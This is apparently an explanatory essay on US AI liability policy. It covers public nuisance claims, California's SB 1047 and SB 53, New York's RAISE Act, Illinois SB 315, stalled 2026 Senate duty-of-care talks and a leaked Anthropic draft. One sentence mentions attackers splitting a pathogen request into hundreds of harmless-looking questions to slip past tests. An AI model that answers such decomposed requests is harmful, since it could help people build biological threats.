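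Public nuisance is an old and famously flexible civil wrong. In California it means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and courts decide what is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing its dangers. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a similar judgment against an opioid manufacturer, partly because it thought the theory had no clear limits.

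California's legislature avoided a duty of care, but developers still face open-ended standards. OpenAI now faces a nuisance claim over AI testing, under a standard at least as vague as "reasonable care". Unlike SB 1047, that standard gives the court no statutory list of considerations and has no cap on penalties tied to the cost of training. SB 1047 left existing law alone, so it would not have prevented a nuisance suit, but it would have given the Attorney General a narrower alternative.

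### The duty returns in Congress

Some advocates had rejected the framework approach before it had a track record. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient", pointing to companies' own reports that their models might help people create biological threats. After the summer's incidents, senators from both parties began to discuss stronger measures.

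*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September 2026 that negotiators were debating a "duty of care" for AI developers, which would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government would be able to block some releases, with federal courts involved in the decision. Four days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the commerce secretary might gain the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

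That last power would combine the two standards that SB 1047 had used one after the other. The developer would be judged on whether it took reasonable steps, as in the final text, but it would have to produce the evidence when asked, as "reasonable assurance" would have required. If the secretary had to answer, developers would also have a procedure that SB 1047 lacked for finding out before a release whether an official thought their precautions adequate.

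The word "known" in Rozen's title would matter a great deal if it appeared in the statute. A duty to mitigate known risks might not apply to the earlier example of attackers who split a request for a pathogen into hundreds of harmless-looking questions, a tactic that no existing test covered. It could also reward a developer for not looking for risks, unless the law treated risks that the company should have discovered as known.

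The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The effect would depend on which laws the wording displaced. If Congress displaced only SB 53 and similar laws, it would replace disclosure requirements with a substantive duty. If it also displaced state negligence law, victims could lose their existing claims, and a federal duty that only officials could enforce might leave developers with less legal risk than before.

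ARI and many other organisations, including two of SB 1047's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. ARI (2026) asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by the government rather than AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. This went further than a duty of care, under which the developer first judges what is enough and an official or court reviews that judgment. Two of SB 1047's sponsors now wanted a federal body to write rules, whereas two years earlier the bill's supporters had defended a flexible standard by arguing that nobody could yet write good ones.

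The senators never agreed on a text. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had already described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October, let a federal judge decide whether to block a release, without owing any deference to the Commerce Department. Developers would have known that nobody could stop a release without a hearing. But the judge, who would probably have had less expertise than anyone else at the hearing, would have had to predict from disputed tests whether the release would cause a catastrophe. After safety advocates criticized the draft, the company said it would revise it.

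| Text | Central requirement | Who decides what is careful enough | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Take reasonable care; write and follow a protocol | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Write a protocol; do not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk | A court | Amended before it took effect |
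| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a framework | The developer; a regulator can require more disclosure | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework; hire a yearly auditor | The developer; the auditor checks compliance | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Senate negotiators' proposal | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks; show reasonable steps on request | The commerce secretary, with federal courts involved in blocking a release | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026 |
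| Anthropic's draft | Keep back a model if a court blocks it | A federal court | Under revision, October 2026 |

While the Senate was stalled, the White House settled for a nonbinding framework, which leading developers accepted around the end of September. It commits them to more internal oversight and independent auditing. Duball cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version of the commitments himself. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.
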